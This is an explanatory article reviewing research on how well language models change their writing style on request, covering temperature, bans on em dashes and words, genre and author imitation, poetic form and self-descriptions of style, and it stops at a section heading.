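# Can language models vary their style on request, and do they describe their own style accurately?

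## What does it mean to control a model's style?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and many of their users care how an answer reads as well as whether it is right. They ask for fewer dashes, a warmer tone, a page in a particular novelist's style, or a birthday message that doesn't sound like the last one. Style here means the measurable features of a text other than its content: punctuation, sentence structure, vocabulary, formatting and length.

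Some of these requests work much better than others. Models also describe their own writing ("I tend to be brief"), and these descriptions can be wrong even when they sound well informed. Both points are easier to understand if you know roughly how a model produces a sentence.

### How a model writes

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words so far. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "so long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that".

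The program turns logits into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. "All" gets a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. The program then picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text to pick the next word.

Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding 5 to all four scores would leave the probabilities unchanged. Researchers measure these gaps in nats. A gap of 0.3 nats, like the one between "all" and "the", makes the leading word about 1.35 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 3 nats makes it about 20 times as likely.

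Temperature is a setting that divides every logit before the draw, and so divides every gap. At temperature 2 a gap of 3 nats shrinks to 1.5, and the odds fall from 20 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. For the four-word example the arithmetic gives:

| Next word | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 59% | 44% | 35% |
| the | 0.9 | 32% | 33% | 30% |
| your | 0.1 | 7% | 15% | 20% |
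| that | −0.5 | 2% | 8% | 15% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token every time, and the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Raising the temperature adds variety, but it also makes unsuitable tokens more likely, and most of the many thousands of tokens in a vocabulary are wrong for any given spot. *Before and After Temperature* (Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 creative prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. At the highest setting, the number of tokens that together held 95% of the probability rose from about 1 to about 131, and the text became incoherent. Two AI judges, told to penalise incoherence, each ranked the three versions of every answer. One put the 1.5 version last on 499 prompts and the other on all 500. Three of the paper's co-authors ranked the answers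 to 150 of the prompts without knowing the temperatures, and they almost always agreed. A larger model may stay coherent at higher temperatures than this one, but the trade-off follows from how temperature changes the probabilities.

Many people cannot change a model's temperature. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Ruby software library, Claude models released after Claude Opus 4.6 return an error for any temperature other than 1.0. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe the same kind of error for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Users of these models can control style mainly through how they word their requests.

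Separate requests also share no memory. A prompt changes the text that the network is working on, but it does not change the network's weights, the stored numbers that training has set. When a conversation ends, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, whatever the model picked up from it has vanished. Even the memory within a single chat comes from software that feeds the earlier turns back in. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for developers who call Claude from their own programs, describes such conversations as "stateless": the developer supplies the earlier turns along with each new one. (Since November 2026 developers can opt to have Anthropic's servers hold the turns for a short while, which spares them the resending.)

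Suppose someone opens ten new chats and types "tell me a joke you haven't told me before" into each. Unless the chat software adds notes from earlier conversations, the model receives the tenth request with no record of the other nine, so only random sampling can make the tenth joke different.

The logits come from training. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering requests. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns to predict good responses to sample requests, and preference alignment,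 which raises the probability of responses that people or other models ranked higher. Developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Most of these checks are for mathematics and other problems with a clear right answer, but some are for style, such as whether a response contains a certain keyword, how long it is, or what format it uses. Because each check is applied to one response at a time, it can be used to reward a model for leaving out a word, but it can't detect whether ten responses to the same request differ from one another.

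### Four requests that are easy to confuse

"Stop using em dashes" is a request to remove one habit. "Write this like Hemingway" is a request for a whole style, most of which the user has not spelled out. "Keep this formal tone for the rest of our conversation" is a request for the style to stay the same across turns. "Give me a different opening every time" is a request for outputs that differ from each other, but the user doesn't specify what any one of them should look like.

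Removing a habit and adopting a style both call for a shift, meaning a change in a model's typical output. A prompt that asks for one is:

> Explain how a kettle works, and do not use any dashes.

We can see whether it worked by comparing the usual answer to this prompt with the usual answer to the same prompt without its last six words.

Spread is how much a model's outputs differ from one another when the same request goes in repeatedly. A prompt that brings it out is:

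> Invent a name for a café. Surprise me.

We can estimate spread by giving the model this prompt in fifty new chats and counting the different names it returns, but we can't estimate it from a single answer. A user who wants a different opening every time is asking for more spread, while one who wants a steady tone is asking for little spread across the turns of a conversation, usually after an initial shift in tone.

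An instruction can produce a large shift with no spread. For example, a model told to answer like a pirate might change every word of its greeting but give the same "Ahoy, matey!" in all fifty of fifty attempts. Researchers call an extreme lack of spread mode collapse, in which the outputs concentrate on one or a few answers even though many would be acceptable.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that the value of variation depends on the task. Varied answers are useful in brainstorming, but they introduce errors when a question has only one right answer, such as the capital of France. Dhingra also separates variety across responses from variety within a single response, and reads the existing research as showing that current models favour the second at the expense of the first. When a user asks for ten café names in one list, the model can avoid repeating earlier names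 because they are already in the text. When the user asks for one name in each of ten separate chats, the model cannot see the names it gave in the others.

People who judge a model by one answer cannot see any of this. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks, and one complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from another. One answer also can't show whether a prompt worked. If the answer contains no dashes, the instruction to avoid them may have worked, or the model may have left them out by chance.

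### Measuring a shift and a spread

The simplest measure of a named habit, such as using dashes, is its rate. A model that puts 12 dashes into 1,500 words uses 8 per 1,000 words. Dividing by length matters because instructions about style often change length too, and an answer half as long will tend to contain half as many dashes even if nothing else changes. The shift is the difference between the average rate in many answers written with the instruction and the average rate in many written without it. The spread for that feature is how much the rates of individual answers vary around their average.

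To measure the spread of whole passages, researchers usually collect several outputs for the same prompt, say 20, compare every pair (190 in all) and average the similarity scores. High similarity means low spread. Parupudi and colleagues list three common measures based on wording: distinct-n, the share of short word sequences that are not repeats; self-BLEU, which scores how much each output overlaps with the others; and compression, which works because repetitive text compresses to a smaller file. Other measures compare embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

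These measures can disagree, and none is the correct one. A researcher interviewed by Reif and colleagues had asked for stories about a boy and his pet. The researcher wondered what to make of a set with many different plots in which the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido. A count of shared phrases could rate those stories as varied, but a reader who kept seeing the same names would not. Reif and colleagues conclude that natural language has no agreed units of variation. Anyone who claims that outputs "vary" therefore needs to specify in what respect.

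Where the possible answers form a short list, a more exact measure is available. Total variation distance compares two probability distributions, for example the mix of answers that a user asked for and the mix that came back. For each possible answer, take the difference between the two probabilities and ignore its sign; add up the differences and halve the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, but the model returns A every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports this behavior in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The difference is |0.70 − 1.00| = 0.30 for A and |0.30 − 0.00| = 0.30 for B. These add up to 0.60, and the distance is half of that, 0.30, so 30 of every 100 answers would have to change for the output to match the target. A distance of 0 means that the two distributions are identical,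 and 1 means that they have no answer in common.

Even a perfect random source will miss the target a little by luck. Over 200 draws from a true 70/30 mix, the distance from the target averages about 0.03, and over 10 draws about 0.11, so small experiments make good samplers look bad. Jang and colleagues used 200 calls and counted only distances above 0.20 as failures, which leaves plenty of room for luck. The distance also does not show what went wrong, so one has to look at the answers as well. An output of 40% A and 60% B is also 0.30 away from the 70/30 target, yet it has plenty of spread and favors the wrong answer.

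### When a model describes its own writing

A self-report is anything a model says about its own habits or likely behaviour. Self-reports about style come in at least three kinds, and evidence about one kind does not settle questions about the others.

If a model promises "I will vary this from now on", we can test the promise by checking whether its outputs vary more afterward than they did before. Both sets of outputs should come from the same conversation, because a promise made in one chat is not part of the text in the next.

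The explanation "I wrote it that way because you seemed to be in a hurry" is a claim about what caused an answer's style. Rereading the answer can't confirm it, because a short answer could have many other causes. To test it, researchers can remove the signs of hurry from the prompt, run both versions many times, and compare the lengths of the answers. If removing those signs doesn't make the answers longer, the explanation is wrong.

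The statement "I tend to be brief" is a prediction about a model's typical output, so a researcher can check it against measured output. "Brief" is relative, so the check needs a reference point, and one option is to compare the model with other models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does this by correlating the models' scores on a questionnaire about themselves with objective measures of their behaviour, with each model as one data point.

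Correlation runs from −1 to 1. If 25 models each rated their own brevity from 1 to 10, a researcher could measure how short their answers were and correlate the ratings with that measured brevity. With a correlation of 1, all 25 models would fall on a straight line, and each one-point increase in self-rating would go with the same decrease in length. With a correlation of 0, the ratings would not help in a straight-line prediction of length. With a correlation of 0.5, they would account for only a quarter of the variation in length (0.5 squared). At that correlation, if both quantities roughly followed a bell curve, the model with the higher self-rating in a randomly chosen pair would be the briefer one about two times in three, compared with one time in two for a coin flip.

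With 25 models, chance alone produces a correlation above 0.4 or below -0.4 about one time in twenty, so a modest correlation from a single study of that size deserves some suspicion. Even a perfect correlation reflects only the differences between models. If every model predicted answers half as long as the ones it then wrote, the correlation could be exactly 1 even though every prediction was wrong.

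## Does a habit disappear when the user forbids it?

The em dash is the long dash that can replace a comma, a colon or a pair of brackets, and many readers treat it as a sign of AI writing. Most keyboards have no key for it, as *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out, so people often have to take extra steps to type one, while a language model produces it like any other token.

Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reported that ChatGPT used to keep using em dashes even when users told it to stop. On 14 November 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that ChatGPT would now comply if users put the request in their custom instructions, a settings field that applies to all their chats. Digital Trends warned that the same request typed into a single chat might still fail.

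### Forbidding the em dash

For *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), twelve models from five companies wrote 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics with two different prompts, producing about 240,000 words in all. One prompt asked only for the essay. The other also asked for flowing prose without markdown, the plain-text notation that models use for headings, bold type and bullet points. With the added instruction, eleven models used no markdown and the twelfth used very little.

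Its effect on dashes varied much more. GPT-4.1 went from 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words to 9.10, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 9.09 to 0.19. Meta's two Llama models used none under either condition.

The instruction had not mentioned dashes, so Freeburg ran four of the models again and added a third condition with one more sentence: "Do not use em dashes." The rates per 1,000 words were:

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
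|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown forbidden | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes forbidden | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All four models used fewer dashes when directly told not to use them, but only two stopped completely. GPT-4.1 still used a third as many as it did without the ban, and it did worse on longer pieces. When asked for 5,000 words on each of three topics, it used 14.03 dashes per 1,000 words without restrictions and 6.97 under the ban. The pieces written under the ban had about 65 dashes in 9,331 words. On the same task, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 12.91 dashes per 1,000 words to zero.

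All of these rates are within the range found in human writing. Freeburg also counted dashes in eight published essays by human writers and found between 0.33 and 17.12 per 1,000 words, with a mean of 3.23. A high dash rate is therefore poor evidence that a machine wrote a text. But a human writer who had agreed to use no em dashes would presumably not leave in 65.

Each model wrote only ten essays per condition in the main experiment (Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three), and individual essays varied a great deal. The four models in the table went through the first two conditions twice, which gives a rough idea of the noise. With no restriction, DeepSeek V3 used 6.95 dashes per 1,000 words the first time and 8.66 the second. So a difference of one or two dashes means little, but GPT-4.1's drop of more than seven is hard to attribute to chance. GPT-5.4's result is less informative because it used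 only about one dash in 1,300 words to begin with. Freeburg also counted only the em dash character, so a model that replaced every em dash with a spaced hyphen would score zero. The paper reports checking for substitutes only in the Llama essays.

The markdown ban did little to reduce GPT-4.1's em dashes, probably because an essay can follow that instruction fully and still be full of them. Headings and bullet points are purely formatting, so a rule against formatting clearly covers them, but em dashes are also ordinary punctuation in prose, which is what the instruction asked for. Freeburg suspects that the habit comes from training on text full of markdown, but this explanation doesn't depend on that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro nevertheless dropped nearly all their dashes under the same wording. Models evidently differ in how broadly they apply an instruction, so a user who wants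 no dashes is better off asking for that explicitly.

### Why a direct ban can leak

An instruction changes the logits, but it doesn't remove any token from the vocabulary. If the forbidden token was originally much more likely than the alternatives, it may still be the most likely after the instruction lowers its logit.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, could avoid a forbidden word. Rana used 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious single-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told the model not to use that word. Rana first measured how likely the word was without the ban. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when that probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more.

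Rana found that when a ban on a word failed, the instruction had usually lowered the word's probability, but not by enough. On 27% of the prompts where the ban failed, the instruction had raised the probability, which gives some support to the popular explanation that naming a word makes the model more likely to use it. But the instruction also raised it on 13% of the prompts where the ban held.

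A dash should be easier to avoid than "Paris", since a comma or full stop will nearly always do instead, but an essay has many places where a dash would fit. Suppose there are 100 such places, and the ban cuts the chance of a dash to 2% at each. If the places are independent, only about 13% of essays (0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times) will contain no dashes. To keep most essays free of dashes, a model has to follow the ban almost perfectly at each place. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 managed this in Freeburg's tests, and they are newer than the two models that didn't, so such simple leaks may already be getting rarer.

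A model that stops using a forbidden word may still write text related to its subject. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were told to avoid concepts such as "knife" and "password". Explicit mentions fell to zero, below the 10% rate in texts whose prompts had never mentioned the concept. The meaning of the texts still leaned measurably towards the forbidden concept, though much less than when the prompt mentioned it without a ban.

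### What takes the place of a forbidden habit

When a user forbids a model's usual option, the model has to use another, and the replacement can become a habit too. The best evidence comes from names in fiction. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. By default, the models repeatedly used names like Elara and Elias. Two named characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average.

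The researchers tested a vague instruction and a specific one. The vague instruction, which told the models to avoid clichéd names, did not help. Of the 20 models, 13 repeated names slightly more than before, and the average change was small enough to be due to chance. A name like Elara becomes a cliché only when it recurs in story after story, and the model can't see its other stories.

The specific instruction listed the model's own 20 most frequent names and forbade them. The chance of a shared name fell to about 1.6%, but most of the remaining repetition came from names that had been rare before. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, named 44 characters Hemlock. Ministral 3 14B went from Elias to Veyra, and Qwen 3.6 35B from Elara to Zog. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another.

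Some of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model names its heroine Elara 60% of the time and Mira 20% of the time, and spreads the other 20% over many names. If a ban eliminates Elara and leaves the other logits unchanged, Mira's share rises to 50%, because Mira had half of the remaining 40%.

Forbidding specific names increased the spread, though a new name became the most common. The most common name made up 21 to 23% of characters without the list and 8% with it, which contradicts the paper's description of the new names as concentrating "just as heavily" as the old ones. The list also made the names stranger. In the English stories, the share of characters whose first names appear in official records of American names fell from 52% to 20%. Llama 3.3 70B got worse by every standard. It rarely named its characters without the list, but with the list it began to name them, calling 78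 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

### What remains when the dashes are gone

Developers have also trained models to use fewer em dashes. We can study these models too to see what is left when a well-known habit fades, although training may have different side effects from a user's instruction.

In 2026 The Economist had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write their own versions of its articles from short summaries. *How to spot AI writing*, published in the Hindustan Times, reports the comparison, which covers 55,940 sentences. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human journalists, and ChatGPT used the fewest of all. But ChatGPT and Claude both used more stock patterns than the journalists, such as "not X but Y", "not only but also" and groups of three. The article gives no rates for any of these.

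*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a report from the search marketing company Graphite, compared 10,000 articles written by people before ChatGPT with 90,000 by nine models on the same topics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did, but it used "corrective framing", meaning phrases like "rather than" and "not just" that say what something isn't, about 12 times as often. Druck found that Claude Opus 5 used dashes at roughly the human rate, while The Economist found that Claude used them more often than people. The choice of human writers could easily explain this difference, since Freeburg found that human rates vary widely.

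Corrective framing has also become more common in research papers on language technology. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that the phrase "rather than" occurred 0.134 times per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers from 2019 and 0.993 times in 1,821 papers from 2026, about a sevenfold rise. Nobody knows how much of the 2026 text was written by AI, so the researchers also had GPT models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Those papers used the phrase even more often.

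The habit also appears in Chinese. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) collected 5,285 answers to Chinese prompts from five commercial models and found the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as in human writing. The human texts answered different prompts, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The researchers also judged whether each use was needed. "The problem is not the processor but the disk" corrects a mistake if the user has just blamed the processor for a slow computer, but the first half is unnecessary if no one has mentioned the processor. Of the 307 model uses they classified, 53% were correct but unneeded, compared with 33% of 33 human uses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the model answers, and the researchers then audited the labels.

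A user could forbid this construction too, but Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that if only the phrase "rather than" were corrected, the same rhetorical move would reappear in other wording. That fits what happened with the names, but they did not test it.

The list of things to forbid would also need constant updating. Druck found around 3,700 words and phrases that GPT-6 Astra overuses, slightly more than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the phrases found across the two models were common to both. Sol wrote "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra wrote "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Some older GPT models overused the word "goblins".

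Other habits are hard to put into an instruction because few users could say what is bothering them. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, compared nine recent models with human writing. All nine more often used a lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one, as in "this asymmetry bites". They also used more pairs of words that rarely occur together. A reader may find such prose tiring without noticing either pattern. These habits are not fixed, though. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons on features that make text hard to read.

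### Can we still tell which model wrote a text?

Counting habits one by one will always miss some. A classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into categories, can use any difference between the texts. If it can still tell models apart after they have followed a style instruction, some of their habits remain.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the other 1,000. It identified the correct model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

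They then gave four small open models one of two style instructions. One limited the response to a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and the other required plain text without lists, bold type or other formatting. The models complied but still differed in many other ways. Accuracy at telling them apart fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% with the length limit and to 91.4% with the formatting ban. Guessing would have scored 25%.

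Much of what remains is word choice. For the five chat models, the classifier still had 88.9% accuracy after Sun and colleagues removed all punctuation and formatting and put the words in random order. When another model paraphrased every response, a classifier trained on the paraphrases scored 91.4%. Readers may not notice these differences, because a classifier can use tiny variations in how often a model writes "the". The first token of a response was enough for about 50% accuracy, partly because GPT-4o often began with "Certainly".

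Those models date from 2024. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* on eight models, including Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 2026. Their classifier was simpler and had only 799 prompts to work with, but it scored 81.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They then cut words from the start and end of each response and removed all formatting, capital letters and punctuation. This removed every em dash, but the classifier still scored 67.0%. When they did the same to full paraphrases of the responses, it scored 55.9%.

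By late 2026 some chatbots could identify which AI had written a text without any special training. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asking which AI had written it, with no list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. It was right for only 20% of texts from eight other companies, and it could almost never name the exact version of a recent model.

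The models also had to explain their answers. Some of their reasons were about punctuation, such as the spaces Claude puts around its dashes, but many were about habits that few users would think to forbid. In these explanations, GPT models hedge their claims and like aphorisms. Claude grants an opponent's point before countering it and ends its stories quietly. Gemini piles up adjectives and reuses the same few names for invented people. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but Desai and colleagues found that three models described the companies' styles in largely the same way.

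None of these experiments tested whether a classifier could still recognise a model that had been told to drop everything on such a list. They also can't detect habits that all models share, since those don't help to tell one model from another.

A model is much easier to recognise in some tasks than in others. The classifier built by Modarres and colleagues was right for 95% of responses to requests for arguments or advice and 88% of creative pieces, but for only 36% of responses that rewrote a text the user had supplied. When the prompt fixes most of the content and wording, fewer of the model's own habits can appear. A user who asks for a draft to be revised will therefore probably see fewer of these habits than one who asks for a new essay, even if neither user forbids any.

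## Can a model write like a different author or in a different genre?

A model has to apply many features of a style at once to write a sonnet or a page in Hemingway's style. It may have learned those features in training, or it can pick them up from a sample. Researchers test the result by comparing the model's text with human writing on dozens of features, or by training a classifier to predict the author, because counting a single feature such as dashes can't show whether the model succeeded.

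### Matching a genre

The linguist Douglas Biber compared genres this way in 1988. He counted 67 grammatical features in many kinds of English text and looked for features that rise and fall together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in stories and rare in legal contracts. Biber grouped such features into six dimensions, and these two belong to the one that runs from narrative to non-narrative. Each text gets a score on every dimension.

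Milička, Marklová and Cvrček used these scores to test 16 models in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025). They gave each model the first 500 words of each of 500 samples of British writing, from news to romance, and had it continue the text. They also told chat models to keep the same manner and style. They then compared each continuation with what the human author had written next, which was about 1,500 words per sample according to *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), their description of the collection.

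The human texts also changed as they went on, becoming on average less chatty and personal in their second parts. The benchmark therefore divides a model's average error on each dimension by a measure of the statistical noise in the human texts' change.

The models stayed about as narrative as the original, and they also matched it on a dimension that Biber linked to speech composed on the spot. They did worst on the dimension that separates texts that depend on their situation, with words like "here" and "later", from texts that spell out what they refer to. All the models were more explicit than the original, and many were much more so. Most were also more informational and less personal than the human author.

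Base models often did better than instruction-tuned ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B scored best, with continuations that differed from the human ones about as much as the two parts of a human text differ from each other. OpenAI's davinci-002, a base model released in 2023, did very well on the dimension where most others failed. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 gave some very different texts almost identical scores. Milička and colleagues also compared two versions of GPT-3.5, one that chats and one that continues a text, though both had been post-trained. The two differed mainly in fiction and were about the same in news and academic writing.

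Base models learn to continue text, so this test suits them. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, found a similar pattern in news openings, where newer instruction-tuned models used less varied grammar and vocabulary than older base models. Because the models also come from different generations, this comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning.

Results were worse in Czech. Several models failed to produce usable Czech, and the best model, Claude 3 Opus, missed its target by about as much as the worst models did in English. That comparison is rough because the Czech scores use their own set of eight dimensions.

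The benchmark can miss spread in a model's output because it averages errors, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. A model that makes half its texts too narrative and the other half not narrative enough could get a perfect score.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, used a measure that would detect this because it compares the whole distribution of feature counts. They also object to the continuation task because five hundred words of a genre already contain its patterns, so the model only has to continue them. Their prompts described a situation, such as who was talking and about what, and left the model to work out the appropriate style. They tested seven open instruction-tuned models on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and BBC news.

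In all five genres, every model's writing differed from human writing more than two samples of human writing would be expected to differ from each other. Conversation was especially hard, and every model made it less personal than real talk. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little. Except in conversation, the models' texts also tended to vary less than the human ones. Bigger models were not reliably better. Qwen models came closest to human writing in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B, a fully open model, came closest in the other two genres.

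Together, the two studies suggest that models follow a genre much better when given a long passage of it than when given only a description, which is all most users provide.

### Poems that go back to rhyming

Failures to follow a requested form are easy to see in poetry because many forms have fixed rules. Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for poems in 24 forms and styles on about 40 subjects, and compared the 5,760 results with poems from two large American poetry websites. About 90% of the models' poems contained at least one rhyme, compared with 65% of the human poems. Four-line stanzas made up 67% of GPT-3.5's stanzas and 60% of GPT-4's, but 17% of the human poets'. The model and human collections contain different mixes of forms, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain.

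The models could follow many formal rules. All but a few of GPT-4's sonnets had exactly 14 lines, which made them more regular than the human sonnets. But the models sometimes reverted to their default form. A limerick has five lines and rhymes AABBA. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for one about social commentaries, it produced five four-line stanzas that mostly rhymed AABB. More often, the models wrote correct limericks but didn't stop after one, so a typical answer ran to 25 lines.

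*Bits of Grass* (2023), an early experiment, found the same default when the request named a poet. Walt Whitman is famous for free verse, but the GPT models mostly answered requests for his style with rhymed four-line stanzas. They usually did so again after the prompt pointed this out and asked for something else.

Heuser (2025), in *Cultural Collapse*, measured how persistently nine models rhyme. When asked simply for a poem, they rhymed 95% of the time. When prompts called for unrhymed verse, they still rhymed 53% of the time, ranging from 25% for Llama 3.1 to 88% for Gemini Pro. Only 4% of the poems by postwar poets in Heuser's historical sample rhymed.

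The 53% figure combines two kinds of failure. Five of the eight prompts explicitly forbade rhyme, so a model that rhymed anyway failed to follow a direct instruction. The other three asked for free verse, blank verse or the style of Whitman. Every model except ChatGPT rhymed when asked for blank verse, possibly because they had not learned that the term means unrhymed verse.

Heuser also had two versions of Llama 3.1 complete real poems from their first five lines. With poems by postwar poets, the instruction-tuned version rhymed about 60% of the time and the base version about 10%. As in the genre benchmark, the base version stayed closer to the text it was given.

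These models are now old, and newer ones may follow such requests better. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), the largest recent study of model poetry, did not check whether poems followed the requested form, but it does show what can stay the same when the form changes. The study collected 1.1 million poems in 15 forms from 16 open models. Every model could rhyme thousands of different words, but the most common 1% of its rhyming pairs accounted for 31 to 50% of all uses. The figure was 12% in 1,442 human poems, though such a small sample probably understates the human figure. All 16 models used the word "light" in more than 40% of their poems. A user who asks for a ballad instead of a haiku will probably get a different form with many of the same words.

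### Imitating ordinary writers

A model is trained on a great deal of writing by and about Hemingway, but probably on little or nothing by the user who wants an email in their own style. It therefore has to learn the user's style from a few samples.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, could imitate 400 authors: 50 journalists, 150 people whose emails became public after the energy company Enron collapsed, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. Each model was given five texts by one author and a summary of a sixth, and had to write the sixth in that author's style.

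The researchers trained a classifier on the authors' real texts and checked whether its top five guesses for each generated text included the right author. They also ran four of the models with the summary alone. The table shows the range across those four models, with the classifier's score on the authors' real texts for comparison.

| Type of text | Summary only | Summary and five examples | Author's real texts |
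|---|---|---|---|
| News | 84–88% | 87–93% | 95% |
| Email | 27–29% | 56–62% | 80% |
| Blogs | 16–20% | 38–44% | 96% |
| Reddit | 19% | 26–36% | 90% |

The high scores for news are weak evidence of imitation, because the models scored almost as well without seeing any of the journalist's writing. Wang and colleagues suggest that each journalist covers distinct topics, so the content of the summary identifies the author. Email is better evidence, since seeing examples of the author's writing roughly doubled the score. Examples also doubled the score for blogs, but real blog posts were far easier to recognise as the author's than the imitations were.

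A second classifier judged whether the imitation and the original text had the same author. It accepted about 96% of the imitated emails and 95 to 97% of the news articles, but only 50 to 66% of the Reddit posts and 17 to 21% of the blog posts. Its results seem to depend on shared content as well, because it accepted about 85% of the emails that models wrote without any examples.

The blog imitations did much better on a third measure, which builds a profile of each author from explicit features, such as word categories and sentence patterns, and checks whether a text is closer to its own author's profile than to other authors'. In a follow-up with three models, the blog imitations passed 83% of the time, about the same as the 82% for bloggers' real posts in the main test. How well models appear to imitate bloggers therefore depends heavily on the measure. The researchers did not ask human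 readers to judge the imitations.

Increasing the number of examples from two to ten barely changed the scores. Choosing examples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. For email, the share of imitations for which the right author was among the five best guesses fell from 69% to 36%. The researchers think that a narrow set of topics shows the model too little of the author's range. They tested only what an ordinary user can do in a prompt, so the results don't cover fine-tuning, steering vectors (directions added to a model's internal activations) or style instructions that a program extracts from an author's text.

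### Editing a model's draft

People can also have the model write a generic draft and then edit it into their own style. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 people doing this for wedding vows, apologies, eulogies and other texts where personal style matters. Each participant wrote two texts alone. For four more texts, they gave the details to OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote a draft that they edited to sound like themselves.

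The researchers measured style with LUAR, a program designed to give texts by the same author similar embeddings. Editing moved the drafts away from the model's writing and towards the participant's own unaided writing. The drafts also moved more towards that participant's style than towards other people's.

But the edited texts were still much closer to the model's writing than to the participant's own. They even resembled other participants' edited texts more than they resembled what the same person had written alone. Participants changed different things but left largely the same things in place.

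The participants didn't notice this gap. They rated the texts they had edited and the texts they had written alone as equally true to their style. Of the 81 participants, 58 said they would prefer to write such texts in future by editing a draft, and 20 said they would prefer to write them alone.

The participants were not necessarily fooled. Their ratings correlated with the LUAR scores at only 0.24, so either they missed things that LUAR measures, or LUAR measures things that people don't regard as part of their style. The scores also relied on two short samples per person, written for different tasks from the edited texts. People may write an apology differently from wedding vows, and that would make the scores understate how closely the edited texts matched their style. The participants also used invented details and didn't send the letters, so they may have edited less carefully than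 they would in real life.

### Newer models with a writing sample

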